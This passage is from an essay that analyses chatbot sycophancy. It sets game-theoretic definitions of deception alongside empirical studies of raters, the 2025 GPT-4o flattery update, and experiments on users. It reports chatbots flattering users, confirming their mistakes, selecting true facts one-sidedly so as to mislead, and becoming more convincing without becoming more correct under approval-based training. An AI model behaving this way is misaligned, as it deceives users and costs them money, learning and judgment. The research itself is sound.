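The test still depends on what the user's payoffs measure, because "do better" means getting a higher payoff. In this game, the user is equally satisfied whether they proceed or revise. If the payoffs measure only satisfaction, no amount of flattery makes revising the better response, so flattery is not deceptive under this test. If the payoffs give any weight to welfare, the limit of three-quarters applies again.

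That limit assumes a user who knows how often the chatbot flatters and adjusts for it. People also form habits without such reasoning. Suppose a user believes every answer, and consults the chatbot more or less often depending on whether they do better or worse with it than without it. A chatbot that praises every plan gives this user an average satisfaction of 9 and an average welfare of 5, compared with 4.5 and 6 without it. If how well the user does is measured by a weighted average of satisfaction and welfare, the habit survives unless welfare has a weight of more than 9/11, or about 0.82.

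Even this probably overstates the correction, because it assumes that losses weaken the habit as reliably as pleasure strengthens it. A meerkat that runs from a false alarm loses its meal at once, whereas the shop user enjoys the praise immediately and loses the savings a year later, perhaps blaming the landlord. If satisfaction keeps people listening, false agreement could become very common without undermining itself, and it would not count as deception under the test, least of all for the users who believed it most. A modeler could avoid this result by defining payoffs as welfare, but that would mean siding with the interest view.

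Fallis and Lewis accept that the idea makes sense, since people who deceive too often usually stop being believed. But they argue that a signal can fail the test without being deceptive, and that a deceptive signal can pass it. They take their examples from the mating game in which terrestrial females give the "terrestrial" call with probability 7/9 and amphibious females give it with probability 2/9. An amphibious female who gives this call misleads the male and benefits. Even if amphibious females always gave it, the male would still do best on the beach, where he gets 8, compared with 5.6 in the water and 4.4 on land. He therefore has no reason to change his response, and the test does not count the call as deceptive.

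The test has the opposite problem with the other call, which amphibious females give with probability 7/9 and terrestrial females with probability 2/9. When an amphibious female gives it, the male's probability that she is amphibious rises from 1/3 to 7/9, so the call informs him. But the test counts it as deceptive, because if amphibious females gave it more than eight times in nine, he would do better to go to the water, where he would have gone with no call.

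The test can miss a chatbot's flattery in the same way that it misses the misleading call. The impatient shop user, who gets 2 extra points from opening this season, proceeds whenever their credence that the plan is sound is above 3/7. Agreement never leaves this user with a credence below 1/2, even if the chatbot praises every flawed plan, so the user never has a reason to respond differently. At the original rate of flattery, the chatbot still raises this user's credence that a flawed plan is sound from 1/2 to 2/3, and the user gets 2 points instead of the 8 they would have got by revising. The test misses this flattery but catches the flattery of a patient user, although both users have come to believe the same false thing to the same degree.

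### One name for harmless and harmful cases

Defenders of the harm clause can reply that definitions without it give the same name to very different acts. For Kenton and colleagues, reassurance that makes a doomed café's last summer happier and praise that costs a shop owner their savings are both deception. They admit that their definition of manipulation, which also leaves out harm, may cover a moving story, or a joke that works by briefly making the listener believe something false. They accept this breadth because they would rather know about every such case, including the beneficial ones. That is sensible for a developer monitoring a model, but calling someone a deceiver usually also accuses them of doing something wrong.

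McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, defines deception as misuse of a signal that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. A sender misuses a signal by using it differently from the average sender in the population. Birch notes that a sender might depart from the average only because it has found a way to be more informative, so misuse alone would be too broad a definition. The payoff clauses have to narrow it, which makes the harm requirement hard for McWhirter to drop. The definition suits chatbots badly. If the senders are all copies of one model that flatters everyone at the same rate, none of them departs from the average, so none deceives anyone, however much the users lose.

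Artiga and Paternotte respond to the complaint about names by naming four kinds of deception. Deception is selfish if the deceiver gains and the deceived loses, mutualistic if both gain, altruistic if only the deceived gains, and spiteful if both lose. Skyrms's weak and strong deception would draw a similar distinction with two names.

These labels separate harmless cases from harmful ones, but choosing a label requires knowing the receiver's payoffs. Praise for the flawed shop plan is selfish deception if the payoffs measure welfare and mutualistic deception if they measure satisfaction. Defenders of the harm requirement can say that the dispute over preferences and interests remains, but is now about which kind of deception occurred instead of whether the chatbot deceived the user. They can add that most people who ask whether a chatbot deceived them want to know whether it wronged them,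 and they could no longer learn this from the word "deception" alone.

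## Whether people knowingly reward false agreement

On the preference view, flattery does not harm people who want it. This defense works only if people know, at least roughly, what they are rewarding. A thumbs-up does not record what they knew, so researchers have had to infer it from other evidence, such as how people's choices change when the truth is harder to determine.

### The rater and the user

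In the shop game, the person who approves of the answer also loses the savings. In training, these are usually different people. A rater reads a question, often written by a stranger, compares the answers and picks one. If the chosen answer is wrong, it harms the users who later get answers like it, but the rater loses nothing.

A rater has little reason to check whether an answer is true. Suppose a rater earns a fixed sum for each comparison and would need ten minutes to find out whether a shop's lease allows it to sell food. Checking would cost the rater ten minutes' pay and help only strangers. Even a rater who would hate being lied to may therefore choose the answer that sounds right.

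The division between raters and users also removes a correction that operates among animals. A male firefly that answers a mimic's flash dies, so the males whose responses sustain the mimicry also suffer the harm, whereas raters who approve bad advice go on rating. Under Skyrms's definition of deception, the sender's gain comes from the rater while any loss falls on the user. If only the rater's payoffs counted, no flattery would qualify as deception, so the harm clause makes sense only if it refers to the user.

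A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up under an answer to their own question has a stake in its being right, and perhaps some pride in the idea it praises. The public collections of ratings that researchers study fall between this case and that of a stranger hired to rate answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three of them. Chatbot Arena is an open website where people put questions to two models and vote for the answer they prefer. Anthropic's HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers told to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Community Alignment, a project meant to capture differences in values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

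### What raters choose

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a language model to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF preference dataset by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted which answer the rater had preferred in 71.3% of new cases. No single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness helped too.

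A second experiment comes closer to measuring what raters know. For each of 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues paired two answers to a user who believed it. One answer agreed as convincingly as possible, and the other explained why the user was wrong. Five crowdworkers other than the user judged each pair without being able to look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

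That pattern suggests that the raters wanted the truth and sometimes failed to spot it. If they had simply enjoyed reading agreement, the difficulty of the question should have mattered much less. But the mistakes were somebody else's, so the raters had no pride at stake, and the experiment could not have detected people who enjoy hearing that they themselves are right.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that training models on human approval can make their wrong answers harder to spot. People had only a few minutes to judge each answer to reading questions and programming problems. Training made the models more convincing without making them correct more often. Although the judges were trying to find the right answer, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

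Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a grading program to rate each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeableness, from strong challenge to explicit validation. They measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival and how often it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
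|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties are the most common result in all three. Much of the remaining gap comes from cases where agreement is right. The gap is about 14 points for valid factual claims in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and a rater who prefers agreement with those claims is choosing the correct answer. Such data can still teach a model that agreement is rewarded, even if every rater wanted the truth.

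The 23.4-point gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the strongest sign in these data that people reward unwarranted agreement, such as agreement with a user who describes a quarrel and wrongly concludes that they behaved well. But the votes don't show that anyone knew the agreement was unwarranted, since a person who believes they behaved well will think the agreeing answer is right. The scale also rates a gentle correction as more agreeable than a blunt one, so voters who like politeness widen the gap without endorsing any falsehood. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, it was only slightly more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and about equally common in both in Community Alignment.

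Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions given to raters explain some of the difference between datasets. Chatbot Arena voters are free to pick whichever answer they like, while annotators in a project about values may be thinking about which answer would be good for people in general. If so, some of the apparent preference for agreement comes from the question the raters were answering.

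Brunnermeier and Parker's account predicts that people will accept less comfort when a mistake would harm them more. In HH-RLHF, the gap shrinks as predicted, from 12.5 points when the stakes of the user's claim are low to 2.9 when they are high. But in Chatbot Arena, where real users judge the answers, it grows from 7.8 to 16.3, which is hard to reconcile with users knowingly weighing comfort against risk. The comparison is rough because it mixes valid claims with invalid ones, and high-stakes subjects may be more emotional.

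### When training magnifies a mild preference

Even a slight bias in the ratings can change a model, because training repeatedly pushes it toward whatever scores better. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this makes false agreement more common. If training is weak, the condition is that, for prompts containing a mistake, answers that agree with it score higher on average than answers that correct it.

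An answer can win most of its comparisons and still score below the average of the alternatives. In the usual scoring method, the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, so an overwhelming win counts for much more than a narrow one. Suppose a chatbot can either agree with a mistaken user or give one of ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer agreement to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth, which explains the mistake very well, to agreement 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall. But if its score is 0, the nine ordinary corrections score −0.41 each and the excellent one scores 4.60, so the corrections average about 0.09. Weak training would then make agreement slightly rarer, although most ratings favored it.

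Strong training pushes a model toward the highest-scoring answers, so a few very persuasive flattering answers can shape it more than corrections do, even if corrections score higher on average. Whether raters' mild preference for agreement does damage therefore depends a good deal on the quality of the corrections they see.

Shapira and colleagues took questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available programs. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the best-scoring reply from larger sets made agreement more common, while on the others it made agreement less common. Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that raters broadly want to hear falsehoods.

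Shapira and colleagues also suggest a reason for the tilt that doesn't require raters to like flattery. Raters may prefer answers that match their own beliefs, so a false answer looks right to a rater who wrote the question and shares its mistake. They conjecture that training is more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, but they have not tested this. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture. The gap for all claims doesn't, since it is larger in HH-RLHF. The two datasets differ in too many ways for either result to confirm or refute the conjecture.

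Some agreement doesn't come from human raters. Developers increasingly use language models to judge responses against written criteria. In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues on a small model, criteria that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played them down. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question added about 7 points with no further training, so a chatbot may flatter users more than any rater asked it to.

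### The GPT-4o update and its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable". The company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. According to a second OpenAI post on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

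The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Some expert testers told the company before the release that the model's behavior seemed off, but trials with a small number of users looked good, and the company went ahead.

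Users' ratings helped produce a model that other users, or the same ones later, found embarrassing. These reactions are compatible because users rate one answer at a time and can recognize flattery as a habit only when they notice the model praising good and bad ideas alike. At least some users seem to have approved only because they hadn't noticed this. But nobody tracked individual users from approval to complaint.

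The August 2025 protests over GPT-4o don't establish that people knowingly reward false agreement, though they seem to support that conclusion. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users demanded it back, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. By then GPT-4o had been in the news for months for flattering people, but the version users lost in August was not the one from April 25, which OpenAI had long since withdrawn. Many of those who protested missed its warmth or a companion they had grown attached to, and some had built their work around it. People can want a warm assistant without wanting false answers, and the protests don't show which these users wanted.

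In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each discussed personal matters with three unlabeled chatbots in random order. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them, and all three had the same instructions on tone. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenger more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

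These reasons look like a considered preference for something other than accuracy, but the participants probably did not think they were giving up accuracy. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated the affirming and the neutral chatbot about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports a clear preference for unconditional validation. Much of the affirmation in such studies concerns how someone feels or what they should do about a friend, and involves no plainly false claim.

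The 1,500 people in Conlon and Schwardmann's study slightly disliked extra flattery. They were making decisions about matters such as investments and forecasts, and did not know which version of the chatbot they had. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. Together with Ibrahim and colleagues' result, these tiny differences are consistent with people liking some affirmation, especially about their own lives, but having little use for more of it when they want help with a decision.

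### What receivers notice

Someone who knowingly rewards flattery must first have noticed it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people notice it, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. The easiest sign to spot is stock praise at the start of an answer, which many users find irritating. Some users check the answer against another chatbot's or a search engine's, or ask the same question with the opposite slant to see whether the answer changes. One user working on a startup deliberately gave ChatGPT bad business ideas, and it endorsed them all.

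The last test works only for people who already know that the ideas are bad. The shop user doesn't know that the plan is flawed, and agreement with a sincere mistake sounds the same as agreement with a truth. False confirmation is harder to notice than praise, which is fairly harmless, and it can cost someone their savings. The forum also over-represents people who noticed false agreement, since those who never suspected it had no reason to post.

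Some of these users know they are being flattered and want it anyway. Noshin and colleagues found people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation who deliberately sought affirming answers and said they helped. These people are real-life versions of the runner who asks for encouragement, and any account that assumes every flattered user is deceived leaves them out. We don't know how many there are, because the study counted words in posts, not people's reasons for rating answers.

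Trust ratings also give some evidence, because users who enjoy a flatterer but see through it should like it more than they trust it. In Naveed and Fain's study, users rated a chatbot told to put accuracy first lower on both satisfaction and trust than a version with no special instructions. Average trust was 3.73 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the ordinary one. In a separate automated test, a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, and the accuracy-first version still ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary one. So people placed more trust in the version that gave way more easily. They had used it only to discuss policy, where this weakness would have been hard to notice.

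*The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, by Michael Thaler (2023; not the Richard Thaler whom Sugden criticizes), reports an experiment in which a sender learned the correct answer to a factual question about politics, such as whether wages had grown faster under Trump, and sent a receiver either the true answer or the false one. The receiver, who had an incentive to judge accurately, rated how likely the message was to be true. Some senders earned more when receivers rated them as truthful, and the others' pay did not depend on the ratings.

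The senders paid for seeming truthful had a share of false messages 7.3 percentage points higher than the unpaid senders, an increase of about a third, mostly when the truth was unwelcome to the receiver's political party. Receivers rated them as no less truthful than the unpaid senders. When asked to predict senders' behavior, receivers did not expect the payment to make a difference.

A second experiment shows why the lies worked. Each receiver first gave an estimate that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A message then told them that the true figure was higher or lower. Their estimate gave them no reason to find either message more credible, yet they put more trust in the one that suited their party. Thaler calls this motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes distort how they weigh evidence. When senders could choose which message such a receiver got, those paid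 according to the rating picked the false one 8.5 points more often.

Thaler's receivers wanted a certain answer to be true, which made them easier to mislead, but they did not choose to be misled and would have gained by judging better. Many people who approve of flattery may be in the same position, including some whose ratings look like the café owner's. The experiment also gives developers a reason to doubt that asking raters to judge truthfulness would stop them from rewarding pleasant answers. Thaler's paid senders were rated on truthfulness, and this made them less truthful.

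### Misled without wishing to be

People can also come to reward false agreement without wanting it. Batista and Griffiths tested their model of a user who mistakes hand-picked examples for independent evidence. They gave 557 people a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them another sequence that fit the true rule.

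A natural first guess is that the numbers go up by two. A chatbot that tries to confirm the guess offers 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule, so the person feels surer without learning anything. A sequence such as 2-8-14 fits the rule but doesn't go up by two, so it shows that the guess is wrong.

| Chatbot's behavior | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
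| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm every guess, and those who got random sequences found the rule five times as often. People don't care whether numbers go up by two, so a wish to hear good news can't explain the result. The chatbot could mislead them through its choice of examples, without saying anything false about the rule. Someone who left the conversation more confident would have good reason to rate it as helpful.

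Some of the users Chandra and colleagues simulated allow for flattery and still go wrong. The mechanism is easiest to see in a user whose only mistake is to suspect nothing. In each round the chatbot chooses between two facts, each of which points to the true answer with probability 3/5. Each fact the user sees multiplies the odds of the answer it points to by 1.5. A user who starts at even odds therefore becomes 99% sure of the wrong answer once the chatbot has presented 12 more facts for it than for the right one.

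An impartial chatbot, which picks one of two facts at random, reports a misleading one 40% of the time. Suppose instead that the chatbot never lies but picks whichever fact better supports the opinion the user has just voiced. If that opinion is wrong, at least one of the two facts will support it 64% of the time, so on average the replies push the user further toward the wrong answer. The user becomes more likely to voice it in the next round, and the chatbot then finds more support for it.

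A chatbot that only selected true facts misled suspicious users more often than one that also made facts up, probably because selected facts look more like what an honest source would report. Chandra and colleagues tested this only in simulation, but they mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose long conversations with chatbots drew them into delusions. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but went on believing it for a time.

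These models show that people can end up approving of flattery without having a taste for it, but not how many real raters lack that taste.

### How to tell the two apart

The most direct test would be to correct raters' mistakes and then ask them to rate the same answers again. A rater who approved a wrong date because it looked right should change their rating after seeing the evidence, while one who enjoys being agreed with should not. Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings came close to this test, but language models gave most of them.

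People may defend their first choice out of pride, so it would be better to compare separate groups than to ask the same people twice. One group would choose between a false agreement and a correction without help, and the other would first learn which answer is false. Suppose 35 in 100 of the first group choose the false answer and 5 in 100 of the second. Then about 30 of the 35 were fooled, and the other 5 would choose the false answer knowingly. The estimate of 5 might be too low, since people who know the truth may feel that they ought to choose it.

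Both answers would have to be equally warm and long. The experiment should also measure accuracy and approval in the same task, which Naveed and Fain did not do. Half of the raters should judge answers to questions they wrote themselves, which would also test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. It would help if each rater estimated how likely the chosen answer is to be true. Someone who gives a high rating to an answer they think is probably false is knowingly rewarding it, and no correction is needed to detect this.

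This design would still miss cases like the café owner's. The correction would end the owner's comfort, so a change of rating afterward would prove little. An experimenter would have to ask the owner beforehand whether they would want to hear bad news if there were any, then compare the answer with the rating the owner later gives.

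## Whether false agreement leaves users worse off

The preference view and the interest view disagree about a flattering answer only if it can please a user and still leave them worse off. Otherwise, a modeler could use either kind of payoff and reach the same verdict. The shop game assumes that what pleases users can conflict with what benefits them. Several recent experiments have looked for this conflict in real users by recording how much people liked a chatbot and some measure of how they fared.

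Whether a flattering chatbot appears to harm users depends on what researchers compare it with. In the shop game, the knowing user's average welfare is 9 with an honest chatbot, 7 with the flatterer and 6 with no chatbot. An experiment that compares a flatterer with a chatbot that corrects people tests for the fall from 9 to 7, while one that compares a flatterer with no chatbot tests for the rise from 6 to 7. The first can therefore find harm and the second benefit without contradicting each other.

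### Mistakes that have a right answer

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two programs that trained models to sort data into two classes. Each program contained four planted errors, such as a ten-to-one imbalance between the classes. Every student used a flattering chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other. For both chatbots, a second language model that could see the solutions identified what the student had misunderstood and passed this to the chatbot. The flattering chatbot also had instructions to support the student's beliefs. Both senders therefore had information about the student's mistake, as the sender in the shop game does.

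Bo and colleagues scored each repair by how much of the gap it closed between the faulty program and a fully repaired one. Students closed 49% of the gap on average with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the flattering one, which is not statistically distinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable on seven-point scales. Seventeen of the 24 did not notice the sycophancy, and some who performed worse with the flattering chatbot blamed their own questions. One student who spent several turns on useless code said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

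This comes close to the conflict in the shop game, because the same people gave the ratings and suffered the losses. The flattery did the students roughly no harm if payoffs are measured by their ratings, but it removed nearly all the benefit of having help if payoffs are measured by the repaired programs. However, 24 people are too few to show that the ratings were equal, and the students did notice some differences. They thought their program had improved more with the corrective chatbot, and they rated that chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives.

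Before and after each task, students rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program, half of them true. Neither chatbot much changed the beliefs that were initially right. The corrective chatbot made the wrong ones more accurate, and the flattering chatbot did not. This matches the shop game, where agreement harms only the user whose plan is flawed. The harm to students also depended on their revealing their mistakes. In pilot sessions, people who simply asked what was wrong with the code got similar answers from both chatbots, so Bo and colleagues encouraged students in the main study to write down their theories first and work from them.

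### Quarrels

Many questions people ask chatbots have no established correct answer. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied personal disputes in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

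Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such support. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. One also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that affirmed or disapproved of their behavior. All ratings used seven-point scales, and the table shows how much higher or lower they were after affirmation.

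| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants were more satisfied and trusted the affirming adviser more, but they were less willing to make amends. Tone doesn't explain the change in judgment, since warm and machine-like replies had about the same effect on how right people felt and how ready they were to apologize.

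It is less clear that the participants were worse off. An apology may save a friendship, but it may also be uncalled for. When participants discussed real quarrels, Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous ones, and nobody established who was at fault. They also measured intentions a few minutes after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologized.

The experiments also had no neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproval making people more contrite. Ibrahim and colleagues compared affirming and neutral chatbots in a study of 1,099 people, who each had one conversation about a conflict. They found that people who talked to the affirming chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to the neutral one. They did not ask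 about apologies, so the two results can both be right.

### Where liking and benefit moved together

The main evidence against a conflict comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who had 1,510 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included estimating a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings and dividing money with a stranger, and most affected the participant's pay. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking for a few minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

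In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than people who decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. This is probably because even a biased list of arguments contains some that the person had not thought of. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

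The extra flattery removed the convergence. It also seems to have reduced the gain in accuracy, though not always by a statistically significant amount. Participants liked the more flattering version slightly less, so the extra flattery seems to have left them worse off whether payoffs represent their preferences or their interests. No group talked to an honest chatbot, so we can't tell from this experiment whether ordinary flattery leaves people worse off than honest advice.

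For decisions that depend on taste, Conlon and Schwardmann measured certainty instead of accuracy. The ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more certain that they had chosen well, which Conlon and Schwardmann treat as a sign of better decisions. Their own data give a reason to doubt this. The more flattering chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one but reduced errors less, so this kind of certainty is closer to satisfaction than to welfare.

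Naveed and Fain found a difference in approval but no clear harm to users. Their four versions of a chatbot ranged from an objective one, told to put accuracy first, to a strongly flattering one that put agreement first. All four scored 53% or 54% on a test of general knowledge, but their scores diverged when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Discussions in which people changed their opinion | Discussions in which people lost confidence | Average gain in email score (0–5 scale) |
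|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

The columns on opinions and confidence come from the 200 people in the policy discussions. They rated the objective version lowest on both satisfaction and respect, giving it 3.66 out of 5 for respect compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering version. The last column comes from another 198 people, who wrote two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbors, and revised them after feedback.

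People liked the most accurate version least, which could suggest that satisfaction and welfare diverge. But people changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions and wrote equally good emails, so the flattering versions did no measurable damage. Both findings are weak evidence about whether flattery harms users, because accuracy, approval and writing quality came from three different tasks. Writing polite complaints may also be too easy a task to reveal harm. The results don't rule out that the strongly flattering version lowered final scores by 0.11 compared with the version without special instructions, which is more than a third of the average gain of 0.30 from feedback.

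These experiments suggest that an ordinary flattering chatbot can help people on average compared with no chatbot, while failing to correct those who arrive with a mistake. Conlon and Schwardmann's averages mix people whose first instinct was right with people whose first instinct was wrong. Skyrms's definition applies to single answers, so Bo and colleagues' results for mistaken students are more relevant to it.

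### Three weeks of affirmation

All of these sessions were brief. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer trial in which 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations over three weeks with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who talked to the affirming chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterward and said they were more likely to act on the advice. They felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

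They were also less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent as much time with other people as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised their standard for social interaction. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by their chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 in the affirming group. This gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction.

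The same group of people rated the conversations higher and their friendships lower. A payoff that records only how pleased a user is with an answer would count the affirmation as a gain, while one that also covered the rest of the user's life might not. But both ratings are reported feelings, so a modeler who measured satisfaction over weeks and across the user's whole life could detect the loss without a theory of interests.

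The loss is small, though, and was one of many outcomes the trial measured. The trial found no difference between the affirming and neutral groups in general mood, how understood people felt by others, or willingness to admit they might be wrong. We also cannot tell whether people would give up the affirming chatbot if they knew about the effect. The 54.6% who preferred it in the separate choice experiment had only three short exchanges with each chatbot, which left no time for such an effect to appear.

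### The parts of flattery that people like

Flattery has several parts, and people like some more than others. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures them separately. Across three studies, 877 people read a conversation between a chatbot and somebody else and rated the chatbot's behavior. Their answers fell into three groups, which the paper calls excitement, uncritical agreement and obsequiousness. The table gives the correlation of each with other opinions of the chatbot, in the second study and then in the third.

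| Part of sycophancy | What readers noticed | Trust | Wish to use it | Quality of its information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Uncritical agreement | Support for the user's views, no questioning | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery, eagerness to please | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 | −0.27, −0.33 |

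Readers liked enthusiasm, disliked fawning and were indifferent to uncritical agreement. Uncritical agreement is the most likely of the three to mislead the shop owner, because a chatbot can be enthusiastic about a conversation while pointing out a flaw in the plan. If the three behaviors can be separated this cleanly, developers could remove false agreement without making users much less satisfied.

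Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that brief political conversations with flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes and validation drove the enjoyment, so a chatbot that validated people but gave them balanced facts might keep most of the enjoyment and change their opinions less. After talking to the flattering chatbots, participants were also more convinced that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They saw these chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they are unlikely to have discounted the flattery.

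Extreme opinions are not necessarily false, so these results are weak evidence that users are worse off. Conlon and Schwardmann add that ordinary chatbots did not affect attitudes in this research, though chatbots instructed to flatter or disagree sometimes did.

False agreement may not be so easy to remove. Rehani and colleagues' participants read strangers' conversations, so their own pride was not at stake. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people discussed their own quarrels with chatbots and gave higher ratings to the one that took their side. People may enjoy it when a chatbot agrees with them even if they don't care whether it agrees with a stranger. Rehani and colleagues' readers also tended to see the more agreeable chatbots as more empathetic, so a developer who removed the agreement might lose some of the warmth that users value.

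### What the measures of welfare leave out

These experiments measured things that usually go along with welfare, such as a repaired program, a willingness to apologize or a rating of one's friendships, but not whether anyone's life went better or worse. The repaired program is the clearest of these measures, since every student wanted one, but even there their real interest was probably in learning the subject. A few minutes with a bad helper did them very little harm.

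Ethical concerns lead researchers to study situations where people have little to lose. Cheng and colleagues concentrated on relatively minor conflicts to avoid distressing people, and Naveed and Fain kept their flattering chatbots to harmless topics. If the harm from a mistake grows with the stakes while the pleasure of agreement stays about the same, such experiments will understate the conflict between users' preferences and their interests. In the shop game, flattery does net harm if welfare has a weight above 0.43. With a tenth of the money at stake, the welfare loss falls from 8 to 0.8, and the weight has to exceed 0.88.

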